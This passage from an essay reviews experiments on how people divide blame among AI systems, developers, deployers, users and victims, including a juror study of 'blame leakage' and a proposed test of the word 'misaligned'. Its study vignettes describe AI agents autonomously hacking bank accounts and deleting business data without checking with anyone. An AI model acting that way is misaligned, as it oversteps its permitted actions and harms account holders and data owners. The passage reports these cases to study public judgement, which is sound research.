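In another study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI system asked a man to make money quickly and he chose to hack the bank. Participants gave him a blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for an AI system that had made the same choice. They gave a rating of 26 to the AI that had made the request. People apparently hold a human to a stricter standard than a machine that does the same thing.

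The fifth study comes closest to showing that a description alone can shift blame. It used the same events as the first study, but Carro and Lagnado described the AI system as two components, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. Average blame for the user was 28, compared with 45 in the first study. Carro and Lagnado think people may have spread responsibility across the components and left less for the user. But the two studies used different participants, and those in the fifth had an additional party to rate. Even so, the result suggests that a company could make its customers look less guilty by describing its product's parts in more detail, so a company that wanted to blame its customers would avoid that detail.

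None of these studies tests the word "misaligned", which never appears in the stories. In the version where the user asked only for money, the story said that the AI system "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the accounts. This wording might have increased the blame, but participants never read the same events described in plainer language. The studies show that people blame a machine that seems to make its own decisions, but not how much of that impression came from the wording rather than the events.

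### When the machine cannot be at fault

A jury dividing fault in a lawsuit has a fixed amount to share out, because the percentages must add up to 100. It can't give any to an AI system, which is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what jurors do with the blame they would have given to the machine. (The lead author is not the Nguyen who criticised the language used about OpenAI.)

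In one study, 199 Americans learned the basic legal tests for fault and then acted as jurors in two of four fictional cases. The cases involved a faked kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Each juror divided the fault among the victim, the AI system, the company that deployed it and the person who used it. In the analysed responses, 36 percent of jurors gave the AI system some fault in at least one of their two cases.

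Most jurors therefore never blamed the AI system at all, although Carro and Lagnado's participants had blamed it heavily. The two studies used different stories and also asked different questions. Jurors who must divide 100 points can blame a machine only by giving fewer points to a person or a company, and these jurors had just learned what counts as fault in law. The way researchers ask about blame may affect the answers more than what they call the machine.

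The jurors who did blame the AI system gave ordinary reasons. One assigned it 65 percent of the fault because it had deleted important data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 35 percent but pointed out that it could delete only what the deployer's settings allowed. The researchers had named the AI system GenAIZ and the company Z Inc., and the separate names might have made it easier to think of them as two culprits.

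Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again among the other parties. They use *blame leakage* to mean blame that moves from the AI system to the victim or the user, although one might have expected it to move to the company that deployed the system.

Three jurors in the manuscript case illustrate the possibilities. Each had first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI system.

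| Juror's second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer takes all of the AI system's share | 10 | 55 | 35 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| The victim and the user take more, and the deployer less | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The juror in the last row raised the victim's share of the blame by 15 points and lowered the deployer's, although nobody had said anything new about either.

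How often blame leaked depends on where the AI system's blame should have gone. If the deployer should answer for its system as an employer answers for an employee, any of the system's blame that goes elsewhere has leaked, which happened in 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the system. If jurors may instead increase everyone's share in proportion, the figure falls to 27 percent. Nguyen and colleagues discuss the view of deployers' responsibility behind the higher figure but don't fully commit to it.

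Neither figure accounts for people changing their minds for other reasons. Someone who divides the same 100 points twice may give slightly different answers each time. The experiment would have needed a group of jurors who answered twice with the AI system still on the list to measure this.

Shifting even a few percentage points of blame to a victim can cost her a lot of money, depending on the law. Suppose the pharmacy's patient has lost $100,000, and a jury first gives the supplier 50 percent of the fault, the pharmacy 35, the agent 15 and the patient none. The judge then tells the jurors to leave out the agent, and they move some of its share to the patient. Under *comparative negligence*, the court reduces her compensation by her share of the fault. Under *contributory negligence*, an older rule that some American states still apply, any fault on her part means she gets nothing.

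| Where the agent's 15 points go | Patient's share | Comparative negligence | Contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the supplier | 0 percent | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| To the supplier and the pharmacy in proportion | 0 percent | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| To the patient | 15 percent | $85,000 | $0 |

Jurors might shift the 15 percentage points of fault to the patient because she didn't mention her antibiotic when she collected her tablets. That would reduce her compensation by $15,000 under comparative negligence and to nothing under contributory negligence, where even one point would be enough to bar her claim. If the jury had already found her 10 percent at fault, the same 15 points would reduce her compensation from $90,000 to $75,000 under comparative negligence. They would make no difference under contributory negligence, because she would already be receiving nothing.

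Jurors might not correct for this even if they knew the consequences. In the last stage of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues showed jurors how much money their percentages would give the victim. Some had learned about contributory negligence or another rule under which the outcome changes suddenly at a certain percentage. These jurors moved their answer across that percentage in only 10 of 258 judgments, although nine of the ten changes favoured the victim.

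If blame leaks to the user instead, the patient is still owed the same compensation, but she may have trouble collecting it from a small pharmacy. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that a victim should be able to recover the full amount from any careless deployer or user. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help when blame leaks only to the victim, as it did in about a quarter of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI.

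Critics of the word "misaligned" often want to say that the machine can't be at fault. Blame leakage complicates their argument, because it starts only after somebody says this. A lawyer who tells a jury that AI systems have no intentions and can't be blamed may be right, but she should also tell them which people made the decisions that led to the harm. Otherwise some jurors may conclude that the victim should have been more careful.

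A critic might expect words like "misaligned" to make people see a mind in the machine and then blame it as they would a person. A 2024 experiment by Minjoo Joo, cited by Carro and Lagnado, found that seeing a mind in an AI system did increase the blame people gave it and reduce the human's accountability. But Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak link between the fault jurors gave the AI system and how far they thought the AI systems they used every day could plan, control themselves or feel. Jurors may have thought differently about the systems in the cases, so this finding neither supports nor refutes the critic's explanation.

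### The missing experiment

To test the effect of "misaligned" directly, researchers would need to give participants the same report of the pharmacy accident with only one sentence changed. Three groups would read that the agent was "misaligned", "defective" or "negligently built", and a fourth would read only that it skipped the check. Unlike "misaligned", "negligently built" implies that the supplier was at fault. If readers of that version blamed the supplier more, it might simply be because they believed the description.

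To reduce this problem, every version should include the facts a careful reader would need to judge the supplier. Half the participants in each group might learn that the supplier tested the agent thoroughly, and the other half that it never tried the agent with a queue. The experimenter could then compare the effect of the word with the effect of the supplier's conduct. This would also provide the check that Hou and colleagues' responsibility rankings lacked. If participants didn't blame a careless supplier more than a careful one, the questions would be too crude to detect an effect of wording.

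Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer that had ignored its test results about as much as one that hadn't tested properly, so the contrast in developers' conduct would have to be strong.

The experimenter should also vary the grammatical subject separately from the adjective. "The supplier sold a misaligned agent" and "the agent was misaligned" use the same adjective but name different parties first. If people blamed the supplier less only after reading the second sentence, writers could solve the problem by rearranging their sentences and keep the word "misaligned".

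Participants could first rate each party separately, as in Carro and Lagnado's studies, and then divide 100 points of blame among the parties, as a jury does. Critics also say that the word directs attention towards machines, so the experimenter should ask participants what an investigator ought to examine next, and let them answer in their own words before showing them a list of options. At the end, participants should explain what they think "misaligned" means. Those who take it to mean wicked might blame the agent much more than those who take it to mean out of adjustment, like a car's wheels, and averaging the two groups would hide the difference.

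The test would need roughly 390 people in each group, or nearly 1,600 across the four wordings, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in blame. This assumes that ratings of the supplier would vary about as much as ratings of the developer did in Carro and Lagnado's studies. With about 80 people in each group, as in several of those studies, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

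New experiments should also vary how much detail participants get. The experiments so far suggest that a word matters most when people know little else, as in Langer and colleagues' first study, and may matter very little in several pages of explanation. Some participants should therefore see only a headline, since many people who hear about an AI accident will never read the report. Others, including some officials who decide what to investigate, should follow a series of accidents over several months, all described in the same vocabulary. Hou and colleagues' experiment could not show how the word affects someone who hears it at work every day.
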